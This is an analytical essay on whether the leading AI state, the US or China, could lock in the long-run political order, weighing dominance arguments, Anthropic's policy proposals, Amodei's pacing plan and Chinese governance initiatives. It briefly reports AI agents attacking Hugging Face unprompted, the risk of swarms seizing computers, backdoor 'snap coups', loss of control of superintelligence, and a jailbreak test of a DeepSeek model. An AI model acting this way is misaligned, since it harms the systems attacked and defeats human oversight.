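# Whether the State That Leads in Advanced AI Could Fix the Long-Run Political Future

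## The question and the five steps it depends on

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence, and both governments treat the contest as a matter of national power. Some researchers and company executives think the first state to control very powerful AI could make its own kind of government the dominant one for a very long time, perhaps permanently. That government might be an autocracy, whose people cannot remove their rulers in free elections, or a liberal democracy, with free elections, individual rights and legal limits on those in power. Others expect that the technology will spread too fast for that, that rivals will resist, or that the leading state's own institutions will fail under the strain. Still others doubt that any government will stay in control of the AI.

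Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, puts the first view about as strongly as anyone has. In "The free world must prevail", part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he writes of superintelligent AI that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". He thinks a lead of a couple of years would be enough for such dominance, and that a dictator with superintelligent AI could end coups and revolts.

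Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks this kind of reasoning gets the timetable wrong. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he criticizes *2028* (2026), a policy paper in which the American AI company Anthropic urges Washington to secure its lead over China. Ding has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which raise productivity across a whole economy once people adopt them widely. They took decades to have their effect. Electricity also changed armies slowly, mostly through communications, transport and logistics and less through weapons. If AI follows the same timetable, a lead of some months in building the best model could fade well before it affects which states can coerce others.

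### Definitions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all cognitive work at least as well as people can, though definitions vary. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), an analysis on the website of the research organisation Forethought, assumes AI that performs every task as well and as cheaply as any particular human. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a narrower definition, AI that performs above at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in almost every field. The distinction matters because Aschenbrenner's claims about military dominance concern superintelligence, whereas *AGI and Lock-in* assumes only roughly human-level AI when it argues that a political order could be made to last.

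An intelligence explosion is the rapid, self-reinforcing progress that occurs when AI improves AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* bases its case for expecting one mostly on arithmetic. The world's research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. The computing power behind the largest training runs grows about 4.5-fold a year, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given performance about threefold, and improvements made after training may add another factor of three. Together, these amount to more than a thirtyfold gain each year. While AI does little of the world's research, this growth barely affects the total. Once AI's share rivals the human share, the total starts to grow at something like AI's rate, and a century of technological progress could fit into less than ten years. This argument concerns the pace of research worldwide. Whether the leading country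 would pull away from the others is a separate question, which depends on whether its AI improves faster than theirs for long enough to matter.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) as a level of technological and other advantages that would let its holder achieve complete world domination. The level required changes over time. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not suffice today. Domination may also require much more than the power to destroy, because the holder may need to be safe from every attack others could mount, now or later. A state that could ruin its rival with nuclear weapons but would suffer the same in return does not have a decisive strategic advantage.

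The phrase "decisive strategic advantage" draws on the earlier idea of a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, used the term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and could control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that one would eventually form, and he named a decisive lead in AI as one of the routes. A decisive strategic advantage is a position from which somebody might build a singleton.

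In a world of many states, a country that adopts a ruinous system falls behind its competitors. Neighbours may intervene, some of its people leave, foreign technology filters in, and better-run societies serve as a model for reformers. Bostrom notes that none of these correctives would operate on a bad singleton. He adds that a singleton "might be perpetually stable", provided that surveillance and other security technologies let it suppress challenges from within, but his short note offers no evidence that they will.

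Lock-in is an event after which an important feature of the long-run future, such as who rules or by what values, is very unlikely to change. *AGI and Lock-in* frames this in terms of prediction, with notable uncertainty about the feature before the event and far fewer outcomes with any real probability afterwards. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) had instead called a feature locked in when it is "almost impossible to change", which leaves open who is trying to change it.

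Under the definition by prediction, an order can also be stable if it can change only through one permitted route, such as a vote. A locked-in liberal democracy would fix elections and rights but leave policy open, while a locked-in autocracy might fix the ruler or the ruler's doctrine. Someone can consistently fear a locked-in autocracy and want a locked-in liberal democracy.

### The five steps

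The claim that the leading state could fix the political future needs all of the following to hold:

1. One state gains a large lead in AI and keeps it.
2. The lead becomes dominance over rivals.
3. The leader's own political system survives the change.
4. The leader spreads that system abroad or protects it there.
5. The result lasts.

The five steps form a chain, so all of them must hold. Someone who gives each step an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about a 33 percent chance. At 60 percent per step, the total falls to about 8 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, and the steps are not independent. An enormous initial lead makes the second and fourth steps easier, but it may well make the third harder, since a power that can overwhelm foreign armies can also overwhelm domestic courts and parliaments.

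People skip step 3 most often. They speak of "America" or "China" winning, as if the same state that entered the period would come out of it.

Step 4 is also easy to take for granted. Aschenbrenner himself hopes that the United States, once clearly ahead, would offer China non-interference in its affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for a ban on the spread of dangerous AI. If that deal held, the Communist Party would still govern China, and the United States would have protected its own system without spreading it.

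Lock-in within a single country would need fewer steps. A dictator with obedient robotic police, a case that worries Aschenbrenner a good deal, might make his rule permanent at home without dominating anyone abroad, if foreigners could not or would not interfere. This would be terrible for the people living there, but it would leave the future of the rest of the world open.

### Who accepts which step

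*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert statements about advanced AI into three schools, which diverge at different steps.

The "dominance doctrine" accepts steps 1 and 2. On this view, once AI does most AI research, any gap between leader and follower can only grow, so even a small head start becomes insurmountable. The leader then uses its AI to develop weapons: cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, defences that stop its missiles, and swarms of autonomous drones. At some point it can neutralise its opponents with little loss to itself and shut down their AI programmes, by threat or by force. Permanence (step 5) follows because nobody is left who could catch up. The doctrine also assumes that the people who operate a superintelligence can control it.

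The extinction doctrine shares most of these expectations about speed and power but rejects that last assumption. If humanity loses control of superintelligent AI, no human political system keeps its power intact, including the leading state's, so the argument fails at step 3. Some outcome might still be locked in, but no state would have chosen it. *AGI and Lock-in* is fairly optimistic that people could solve the control problem given enough time, but it accepts that if they fail and keep building more capable systems anyway, the likely alternative to a stable human order is a world under misaligned AI.

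A wide range of people hold the replacement doctrine, the view that AI will take over much human work without giving any one actor the means to prevail over all others. They can accept step 1 and reject step 2. Ding fits best in this group, though he also doubts later steps. Against step 4, he cites two scholars of internet governance, Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who observe that the existing internet failed to liberate China, Russia or Iran. They see no reason why Chinese-built infrastructure would be more successful at making other countries authoritarian.

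Two other positions do not fit neatly into the three schools. The first is that one state could gain a lasting lead, perhaps even dominance, but that the real contest is over who controls the AI inside that state. Amadori and colleagues themselves warn that whoever commands a superintelligence could stage a "snap coup", for instance through a backdoor planted by an engineer or a hacker, and they think democracies are especially exposed. On this view, step 3 is the most likely to fail, and a race between states could end with a small group in control of one of them. The second position is that rivals will act while step 2 is under way, because a state that expects to lose everything has reason to sabotage the leader or attack it first. Aschenbrenner also sees this danger.

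Anthropic's position is harder to classify than its critics suggest. It wants step 1 to happen, with a lead of 12 to 24 months, and expects such a lead to shift the military balance. It does not assert step 5. On step 3, it lists domestic political stability as one of four fronts of the competition but says it will not focus on that front.

The survey is useful for finding where people disagree. It draws on public statements, many of them essays, company posts and social media remarks, and it does not count how many experts hold each view or test whether any view is right. Amadori and colleagues also say that the boundaries between views are porous and that many experts hedge.

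### Three outcomes that people confuse

Much of the argument goes astray because "winning" can mean at least three things.

The mildest is influence over whose safety tests, technical standards and terms of trade other countries adopt. Much of Anthropic's paper concerns this. Its central claim about politics is that the countries where the most advanced AI is built will shape the "rules and norms" for its use. It describes a chance to "lock in" a lead, meaning to secure one of a certain length, and explicitly rejects the picture of a race with a finish line.

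Dominance for some decades is a larger prize. The leader can coerce its rivals and would win a war against them with few losses. Aschenbrenner compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed much of the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war, with 292 coalition deaths. The war shows what a technological lead can do to an army, but Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years, so it is a poor example of what such a lead does to a political system.

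The permanent lock-in that *AGI and Lock-in* mainly discusses would last at least millions of years, and even one million years is twenty thousand times as long as fifty years of dominance. The paper argues that AGI would make such stability feasible, for instance by keeping an institution's values in AI systems that do not age or die, but it says little about how likely anyone is to attempt it. Its strongest claim assumes that a large majority of the economic and military powers have already agreed to set up the institution and have given it the means to defend itself. The paper therefore bears on step 5 and assumes the dominance.

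Nuclear weapons show how far apart the first and third outcomes can be. The United States had the bomb first and shaped the rules for it, but doing so did not settle how its main rival would be governed. Situational Awareness cites the non-proliferation regime as the precedent for AI. Under that regime, the United States offered help with peaceful nuclear technology, other countries agreed not to build bombs, and American military power ultimately backed the bargain. The Soviet Union had tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test, and later helped draft the non-proliferation treaty. Its Communist Party ruled until 1991.

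Most of the world could run on American AI, or on Chinese AI, without the arrangement being permanent. Governments can change suppliers and renegotiate standards, and a rival can offer something better or cheaper. A case for lock-in has to show that nobody, including foreign competitors and the leader's own citizens, could later undo the arrangement, and evidence about exports and standards does not show that.

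### The candidates in late 2026

Two states are serious contenders for the lead in advanced AI. According to Anthropic, China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded and highly talented laboratories near the frontier. A few private companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, do most of the American work. China has large technology groups such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American companies and dozens of Chinese ones, with the Chinese group changing over time. Most of the Chinese companies release their best systems as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can download, run and alter. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, the United States has roughly 16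 times China's AI computing power, and China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

American export controls account for part of that difference, and in autumn 2026 Washington tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese firms through data centres elsewhere in Asia. Estimates of China's lag range from about six months (80,000 Hours) to as many as nine (Tom's Hardware, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, puts the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record.

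Nobody has settled how large a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington and finding no one with a clear answer. Anthropic's target is 12 to 24 months, and Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War assumes a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, which neither country has built. A gap of six to nine months falls short of both. Aschenbrenner does allow that a rapid intelligence explosion could make a lead of only months decisive.

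## The case that democracies must lead

People who want the United States well ahead usually start from what China's government might do with the same technology. Spelled out, their argument has four premises:

1. AI much more capable than people will arrive within a few years and will give whoever controls it great military and political power.
2. No country can prevent this by holding back, because others will carry on.
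3. Only the United States and China have a realistic chance of getting there first.
4. An autocracy with such AI could make its rule nearly impossible to overthrow, at home and perhaps abroad.

Democracies should therefore develop advanced AI first, with enough of a lead to proceed with some caution. The argument compares democracies with autocracies, so it can hold even if American government isn't admirable, as long as elections, courts and a free press make the worst uses of AI less likely or easier to reverse.

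In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner writes that he believes in democracy because he does not know what the right values are, and he trusts systems that let people experiment, compete and correct their mistakes. On this view, an American victory would keep the long-run future open rather than lock it in. But he also thinks that anyone who holds superintelligence will feel a "terrible temptation" to crush dissent and impose a grand plan. He offers mainly the hope that the constitutional tradition of the American founders will hold against it.

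In a Washington Post op-ed of July 2024, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued that either the United States and its allies would build AI that spreads its benefits widely, or authoritarian governments would use AI to cement and expand their power. He wrote that there was "no third option". He called for better security at AI companies, many more data centres and power plants, a clear export policy and new international institutions.

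Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed a fuller strategy that October in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about how AI could cure disease and relieve poverty. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, build quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition could use the resulting advantage, even if temporary, to achieve military superiority and to offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better by accepting the same offer than by competing. Amodei called this strategy an "entente" and its most hopeful result an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed and democracies had no serious rival. The physicist Max Tegmark attributes the name to both Amodei and the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and says the strategy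 is gaining support among American national-security officials and technologists.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei describes what he fears would happen without such a coalition. He compares advanced AI to 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing in one country around 2027. If that country's military controlled them and no other state had anything similar, the contest would resemble "a war between humans and mice". A ruler with such AI would also no longer need people willing to carry out repression. And since each generation of AI can help build the next, whoever is ahead at the critical moment may be very hard to catch.

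### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's 2028 paper proposes policies to address these worries. In its first scenario, the United States closes the gaps in its chip controls, stops Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones without permission, and promotes American AI abroad. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and their lead is growing. American AI runs much of the world economy, while Chinese AI companies sell mainly to a small group of autocracies. The United States also has more bargaining power with China.

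In the second scenario Washington leaves the gaps open or loosens its controls. Chinese models are a few months behind the best American ones, but Beijing puts them to use faster. Cheap models running in data centres built by Huawei and Alibaba win much of the market in poorer countries, and Chinese military hackers get further into foreign infrastructure.

The paper's introduction discusses China catching up and even overtaking. The scenario itself is milder, and its gap in model quality looks much like that of 2026, when most estimates already put China six to nine months behind. Anthropic therefore has to explain why a rival still slightly behind would end up shaping the rules for everyone.

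Anthropic's explanation relies on the competition having four fronts: intelligence (who builds the most capable models), domestic adoption (who makes best use of them at home), global distribution (whose chips and models the rest of the world runs on) and resilience (who stays politically stable through the upheaval). Anthropic ranks intelligence first because better models help on the other fronts, but it thinks a country with slightly worse models could still win by adopting and selling them faster. Amodei had made a similar claim about the military in a January 2025 post that Ding quotes in ChinAI, writing that even at parity, China could probably direct "more talent, capital, and focus" to military uses.

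Ding thinks the evidence points the other way. Chinese businesses have adopted cloud computing at about half the American rate, despite the strength of companies such as Alibaba Cloud, and his forthcoming study finds China well behind in sharing technology, facilities and staff between civilian industry and the armed forces. Cloud computing is an imperfect guide to AI, but the adoption figures record what happened, whereas Anthropic mostly cites Beijing's plans, such as its "AI+" programme for spreading AI through the economy. I would give the plans less weight, so I find the second scenario possible but not well supported.

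Anthropic also expects a large lead to make AI safer. When two countries are nearly level, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. With a comfortable lead, the United States could take more care and would have more influence over Chinese practice. Anthropic says it supports talks with Chinese experts and thinks they would go best if the United States had such a lead. It notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cites a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for evading safeguards. American models complied with 8 percent.

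These figures are a reason to worry about Chinese models, but they are not evidence that a bigger American lead would improve them. Ding cites theoretical work by Armstrong and colleagues, which found that adding competitors makes matters worse at low levels of capability but better at high ones when each team's progress is private. He also points out that tighter chip controls could damage the cooperation Anthropic says it wants, including any scheme that uses the chips themselves to help verify an agreement.

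Aschenbrenner gives a more pessimistic reason for securing the lead before negotiating. He argues that arms control worked in the 1980s partly because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so neither would have gained much by secretly building more. If a few months' progress in AI could be decisive, a secret programme would bring a far greater advantage, and neither side could trust the other not to run one. He therefore expects a deal to hold only once the United States has clearly won, which is a stronger claim than Anthropic makes.

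### How long the lead is supposed to last

Anthropic rejects the idea of a finish line because it expects an ongoing contest, and it asks for a "near-term" lead. The paper does not imply that China could never recover after 2028. A reader can accept all of its policy proposals and still think that the world's political future will be undecided in 2060.

Some passages do lean towards a stronger view. In the first scenario, the American lead attracts allies, who strengthen it. Elsewhere, Anthropic argues that an advantage in computing power compounds into better algorithms and then into a "durable lead in AI itself". If such feedback continued for decades, it might produce something like permanent dominance. But Anthropic does not estimate how strong the feedback is or say what might interrupt it.

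The claims about permanence come from Aschenbrenner and from Amodei's personal essays. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could make dictators safe from overthrow, and that a country months behind might be "permanently left behind". Amodei warns that governments could use AI to take away people's freedom permanently. He calls the democratic counterpart an "eternal 1991". In the Wall Street Journal, Amodei and Pottinger (2025) promised only a "historic advantage" for the United States and the free world.

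Apart from Amodei's phrase "eternal 1991", these authors present permanence as something autocrats might achieve. They say much less about how a democracy would achieve it, which is odd if the technology is the same. This is probably because a democracy leaves its opponents free to compete, and so gives up some of the tools that would make its rule permanent. Each new government would therefore have to maintain the democratic lead, or else the democracies would have to stop every autocracy from building comparable AI, more or less indefinitely.

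Amodei and Aschenbrenner also want different things from victory. Amodei worries that the world could split into several autocratic spheres, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, each able to repress its own people but none able to conquer the others. This is the kind of third option that Altman ruled out, and an American lead alone would not prevent it. Amodei wants democracies to use their intelligence services to weaken autocracies from within, and thinks a dominant coalition could contain them and limit their abuses. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal with China would rule out weakening it from within, since the deal promises non-interference.

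### The official American case

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, describes a race for global dominance in which the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, had said that January that no American should accept a world in which China could "outcompete us in AI". In February he warned that China would win if the United States hobbled itself with unnecessary regulation. (*Beyond human control* (2025) quotes both remarks.) Trump himself said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins".

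This argument is about national advantage, and it does not depend on lock-in or even on superintelligence. Someone who thinks AI will be only the most important industry of the next twenty years could accept all of it. The form of government matters much less here than in Amodei's argument.

The practical disagreements follow from this. If winning means having the most customers, selling American chips widely looks like progress, and some people apply that reasoning to China. Amodei compares selling chips to China to giving North Korea nuclear weapons and boasting that Boeing made the casings. Anthropic supports exporting American AI to other countries, though, and praises the administration for doing so. It also wants some regulation at home, which Sacks treated mainly as an advantage for the competition.

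### Slowing down while staying ahead

In January 2026 Amodei called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would keep going. But by September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he was writing that companies must improve their models more slowly, though he did not want them to halt training.

He gives two reasons for the change. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over computers across the internet. His plan begins with outside evaluators working inside AI companies with employee-like access, a step Anthropic committed to. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety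 standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments where the law is an obstacle. Finally, the democracies would seek an understanding with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone could verify it.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei insists a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. He wants Washington to refuse to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling, theft of models and the use of American chips through foreign data centres.

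The September essay is less of a reversal than it looks. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei had already suggested that chip controls would give democracies extra time to build AI more carefully. Aschenbrenner had the same idea in 2024, and gave the example of a six-month delay during an intelligence explosion. In principle, then, leading and being cautious are compatible, because a country that is ahead can give up some of its lead to proceed more carefully.

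Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. But if China is about seven months behind and continues at its present speed, a one-year American delay would put China ahead. The plan therefore works only if slowing the United States also slows China.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* makes a good case that an American slowdown would slow Chinese AI too, at least partly. Chinese laboratories follow the American ones closely. They train on the outputs of American models, adopt methods others have already proved, and buy training data after the price has fallen. If American laboratories slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy. On ChinaTalk's estimate, China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow at all.

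ChinaTalk considers two ways of slowing down. One is to restrict what companies can use, such as computing power or AI that automates AI research. This would shorten the lead, though less than one might expect, because each further step in capability takes several times more computing power. Suppose, in line with ChinaTalk's figures, that a sixteenfold advantage in computing power gives a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so if American companies gave up half their computing power, they would lose only about three months of the lead, but they would also gain only about three months of extra time. To gain a whole year, they would have to cut their computing power roughly thirteenfold, which would use up nearly all of the advantage, except to the extent that China slowed down too.

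The other way is to wait longer before releasing finished models. This probably preserves the lead and might even widen it, since Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from. But ChinaTalk acknowledges that the delay would not slow the growth of capabilities, and Amodei's first worry is AI that improves AI inside the companies, where a later release date makes little difference.

The United States could slow down modestly and keep its lead, especially if chip controls tighten at the same time. A slowdown of one or two years, which Amodei says would greatly reduce the danger, probably requires Chinese cooperation or a much larger lead than the United States has. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, goes too far in treating any slowdown as a benefit to China, but Amodei is also too optimistic in assuring readers that the United States can pace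 itself without losing its lead.

### Commercial interest

Most of the people making this case stand to gain from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology executives promoted the idea of a race in Washington. The day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell the president that America must win the "AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen used the Chinese threat to argue against safety regulation. In his op-ed, Altman asked for the data centres and power plants that OpenAI needs. Aschenbrenner later founded an AI investment fund that, according to Aalborg University, manages more than $1.5 billion. Anthropic's proposals would hold back its Chinese competitors and enlarge its foreign market. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered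 the Hardest Test* that some readers took the September essay for marketing ahead of the company's stock-market listing, though he chose to take Amodei's worries at face value.

Anthropic can cite some cases where it acted against its own commercial interest. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, said it had become the only frontier AI company to refuse service to majority-Chinese-owned businesses anywhere in the world. Amodei also lists AI companies among the actors that might misuse AI to seize power, even though he runs one. Chip controls reduce American chipmakers' sales, so there are financial interests on the other side of the argument as well.

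None of this settles whether the case is true, and I would be more suspicious of some claims than others. Independent researchers estimate the size of China's lag and the effect of chip controls, so the companies' motives matter little on those questions. Motives matter more for claims that outsiders cannot easily check, above all the claim that transformative AI is about to arrive and so there is little time to act. Ding notes that Amodei's date was 2026 or 2027 when he wrote in January 2025, and that Anthropic's had become 2028 by May 2026. A slip of a year or so doesn't refute the forecast, but a deadline that keeps moving is a poor reason to adopt a policy without debating whether it is wise.

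### Provocation

The other common complaint is that talk of a race helps start one. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that his account helps create the dangerous world it claims to describe. Another essay there, *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, accuses Amodei of ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look aggressive to another, which then arms itself.

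Beijing's response to the September essay fits this worry. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry dismissed the plan in those terms, and that the state-owned Global Times called it an attempt to preserve American hegemony and shut China out of AI governance. In the essay, Amodei asked for both China's eventual cooperation and measures to keep China behind, so the reaction was hardly surprising. But the reaction is weak evidence about Chinese intentions, because a government would denounce export controls that hurt it whether or not it felt provoked.

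Anthropic answers that China was already competing. Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 strategy and its national chip fund years before the American controls, and Chinese military strategists already plan to use AI to overtake the United States. So the controls did not create China's ambition, though they may have increased it.

Aschenbrenner's text makes that harder to dismiss. He writes about what will happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party wakes up to AGI, and expects an extraordinary effort from then on. So he too thought, in 2024, that China was doing much less than it could. He expects leaps in capability and soaring AI revenues to wake the Party up, whatever anyone in Washington says. If he is right, softer language would change little. But if Chinese leaders respond to what they think the United States intends to do with its lead, then arguing for that lead by promising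 that they will have no choice but to accept American terms could help provoke the effort he expects.

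## What China says it wants, and what it might do with a lead

The Chinese government says that no single country should dominate AI. It has set out this position mostly in documents written for other governments, beginning with the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The ministry wrote that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, regardless of "size, strength, or social system". It added that suppliers of AI should obey the laws of the countries they sell to, and that nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion abroad or interfere in another country's social order.

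"Social system" is the Communist Party's usual term for what separates its rule from liberal democracy, so the ministry was asking, in part, that nobody use AI to weaken one-party rule. It also listed democracy and freedom among "humanity's common values". The Party prefers that phrase to "universal values" because it lets each government decide what those values mean.

The ministry's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) turned these principles into 13 proposals. They include treating the United Nations as the main channel for AI governance, settling technical standards through existing international bodies, building open-source communities across borders and helping poorer countries get computing power. At the same conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang proposed a new body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Chinese officials called it a "useful supplement"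 to the UN, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025).

Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in July 2026 and eight more soon joined, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). Members include Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Iran, but also Brazil, South Africa, Senegal and Indonesia, which are electoral democracies. No G7 country has joined. A Chinese agency estimates that the members account for nearly half of the world's territory and population. Because most members have little AI capability of their own, SESEC considers it an open question whether WAICO will allow real pluralism or mainly spread Chinese standards.

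Xi told the July 2026 conference that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country" (Xi 2026, *Full text*). He promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, AI centres run with six regional organisations, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. A thousand training places a year is a modest programme for the whole developing world. It might win China some goodwill and some customers, but that is the mildest sense of "winning" and far from control over how anyone is governed.

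### The charge of hegemony

Beijing's complaint about American chip controls follows from the claim to equal access. If AI will drive growth in every industry, a country that decides who may buy advanced chips also largely decides who may become rich and powerful. Washington justifies the controls on national security grounds, but they restrict civilian companies as well as the army, so Chinese officials conclude that the real purpose is to keep China in second place. In 2023 the Foreign Ministry objected to "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" without naming the United States, and in 2026 Xi opposed "overstretching the national security concept". PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026) summarises the official view more bluntly, as a charge that Washington is breaking up supply chains to preserve its technological hegemony.

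The charge that the United States is trying to hold China down fairly describes what some Americans want, given the White House's talk of dominance and Amodei's plan for an entente, but it describes American policy less accurately. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government with a settled plan to hold China down would be unlikely to do that, even if it tightened other rules later.

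China also uses its control of supply chains to put pressure on other countries. In October 2025 it announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, then suspended most of them after a deal with Trump. Its commitment to sharing AI may also be conditional. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on Xi's speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies mentions press reports that Beijing may restrict access to Chinese open-source models. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees commercial pressure to restrict access too, because training costs are rising and companies need the revenue.

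Schaefer thinks the popularity of open Chinese models gives Beijing a rare chance, for now, to make other countries depend on its technology. That dependence would be weaker than dependence on imported chips, because a country that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever Beijing decides, though it might not get the next version.

### Whether China is racing to AGI

The main domestic policy, AI Plus, promotes the use of AI throughout the economy. In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, set targets of more than 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Officials at the 2026 conference also described AI as "a key variable" in economic growth, according to China Daily's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026). Neither AGI nor superintelligence appears in the 2023 initiative, the 2025 action plan or Xi's speech,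 although Xi asked how people should get along with "thinking machines".

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They see none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race and no sign, "at any rate in public", that China is trying to beat the United States to it. They also cite the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues that American-linked actors have constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing for lasting dominance.

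This is reasonable evidence against a public crash programme and much weaker evidence about a secret one. Rendall and colleagues rely largely on other people's readings of Chinese policy, and an unhurried China helps their wider case that Washington should avoid provoking a race. But China's conduct gives them some independent support. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. A government that expected the next two years to determine the course of the century would probably have let its companies buy every chip they could get. Beijing seems to have cared more about building up its own chipmakers, which makes sense if it expects the competition to last decades.

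On the other side, the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making group, called for attention to "general artificial intelligence" as early as April 2023, though the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI. Several Chinese companies are much more explicit. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has said that AGI is its goal. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, told a conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that superintelligence was the aim. Alibaba was already spending 380 billion yuan over three years on computing and AI infrastructure. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

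Companies' ambitions are not government policy, and American founders also say they are building superintelligence. But if the Chinese government changed its mind and decided to pursue AGI, it would already have laboratories a few months behind the American ones, staffed by people who want to build it.

The emphasis on applications is also hard to interpret because China is short of chips. The government might concentrate on factories and hospitals because it cares most about them, or because it cannot win a race to train the most advanced models. Either motive would produce the AI Plus policy. If Beijing suddenly had plenty of chips, its use of them would be better evidence of its priorities, especially whether it pooled them in one national project.

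Xi's remarks on safety are another sign that official thinking is changing. His speech called for measures "to forestall loss of control", which Arcesati identifies as his first known reference to that risk in AI specifically. She doubts that he means what Western safety researchers mean by the phrase, because a Party theory journal had just used a broader idea of human control that includes preserving human judgment. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, another contributor to the forum, connects the change to Chinese models approaching the frontier. Lu says officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while those models lagged.

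Anyone who hopes for restraint will welcome this, along with Trump and Xi's agreement in September 2026 to set up a dialogue on advanced AI. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the American side expects the dialogue to cover pre-release testing and alerts about serious incidents. But a leader who comes to believe that AI could escape human control probably also believes that it could be extremely powerful, so he could decide either to negotiate or to race.

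On present evidence, the Chinese state is promoting the use of AI, while Chinese companies pursue AGI and stay close behind American ones. China could still take the lead without speeding up, if American companies slowed down and Chinese ones did not.

### Chinese theories of world order

Chinese scholars disagree about what should replace American predominance. Yan Xuetong, a prominent international-relations theorist at Tsinghua University, expects two superpowers to compete mainly over digital technology. He describes an "uneasy peace" in which nuclear weapons rule out direct war and neither side absorbs the other. If he is right, the lock-in argument fails at step 2.

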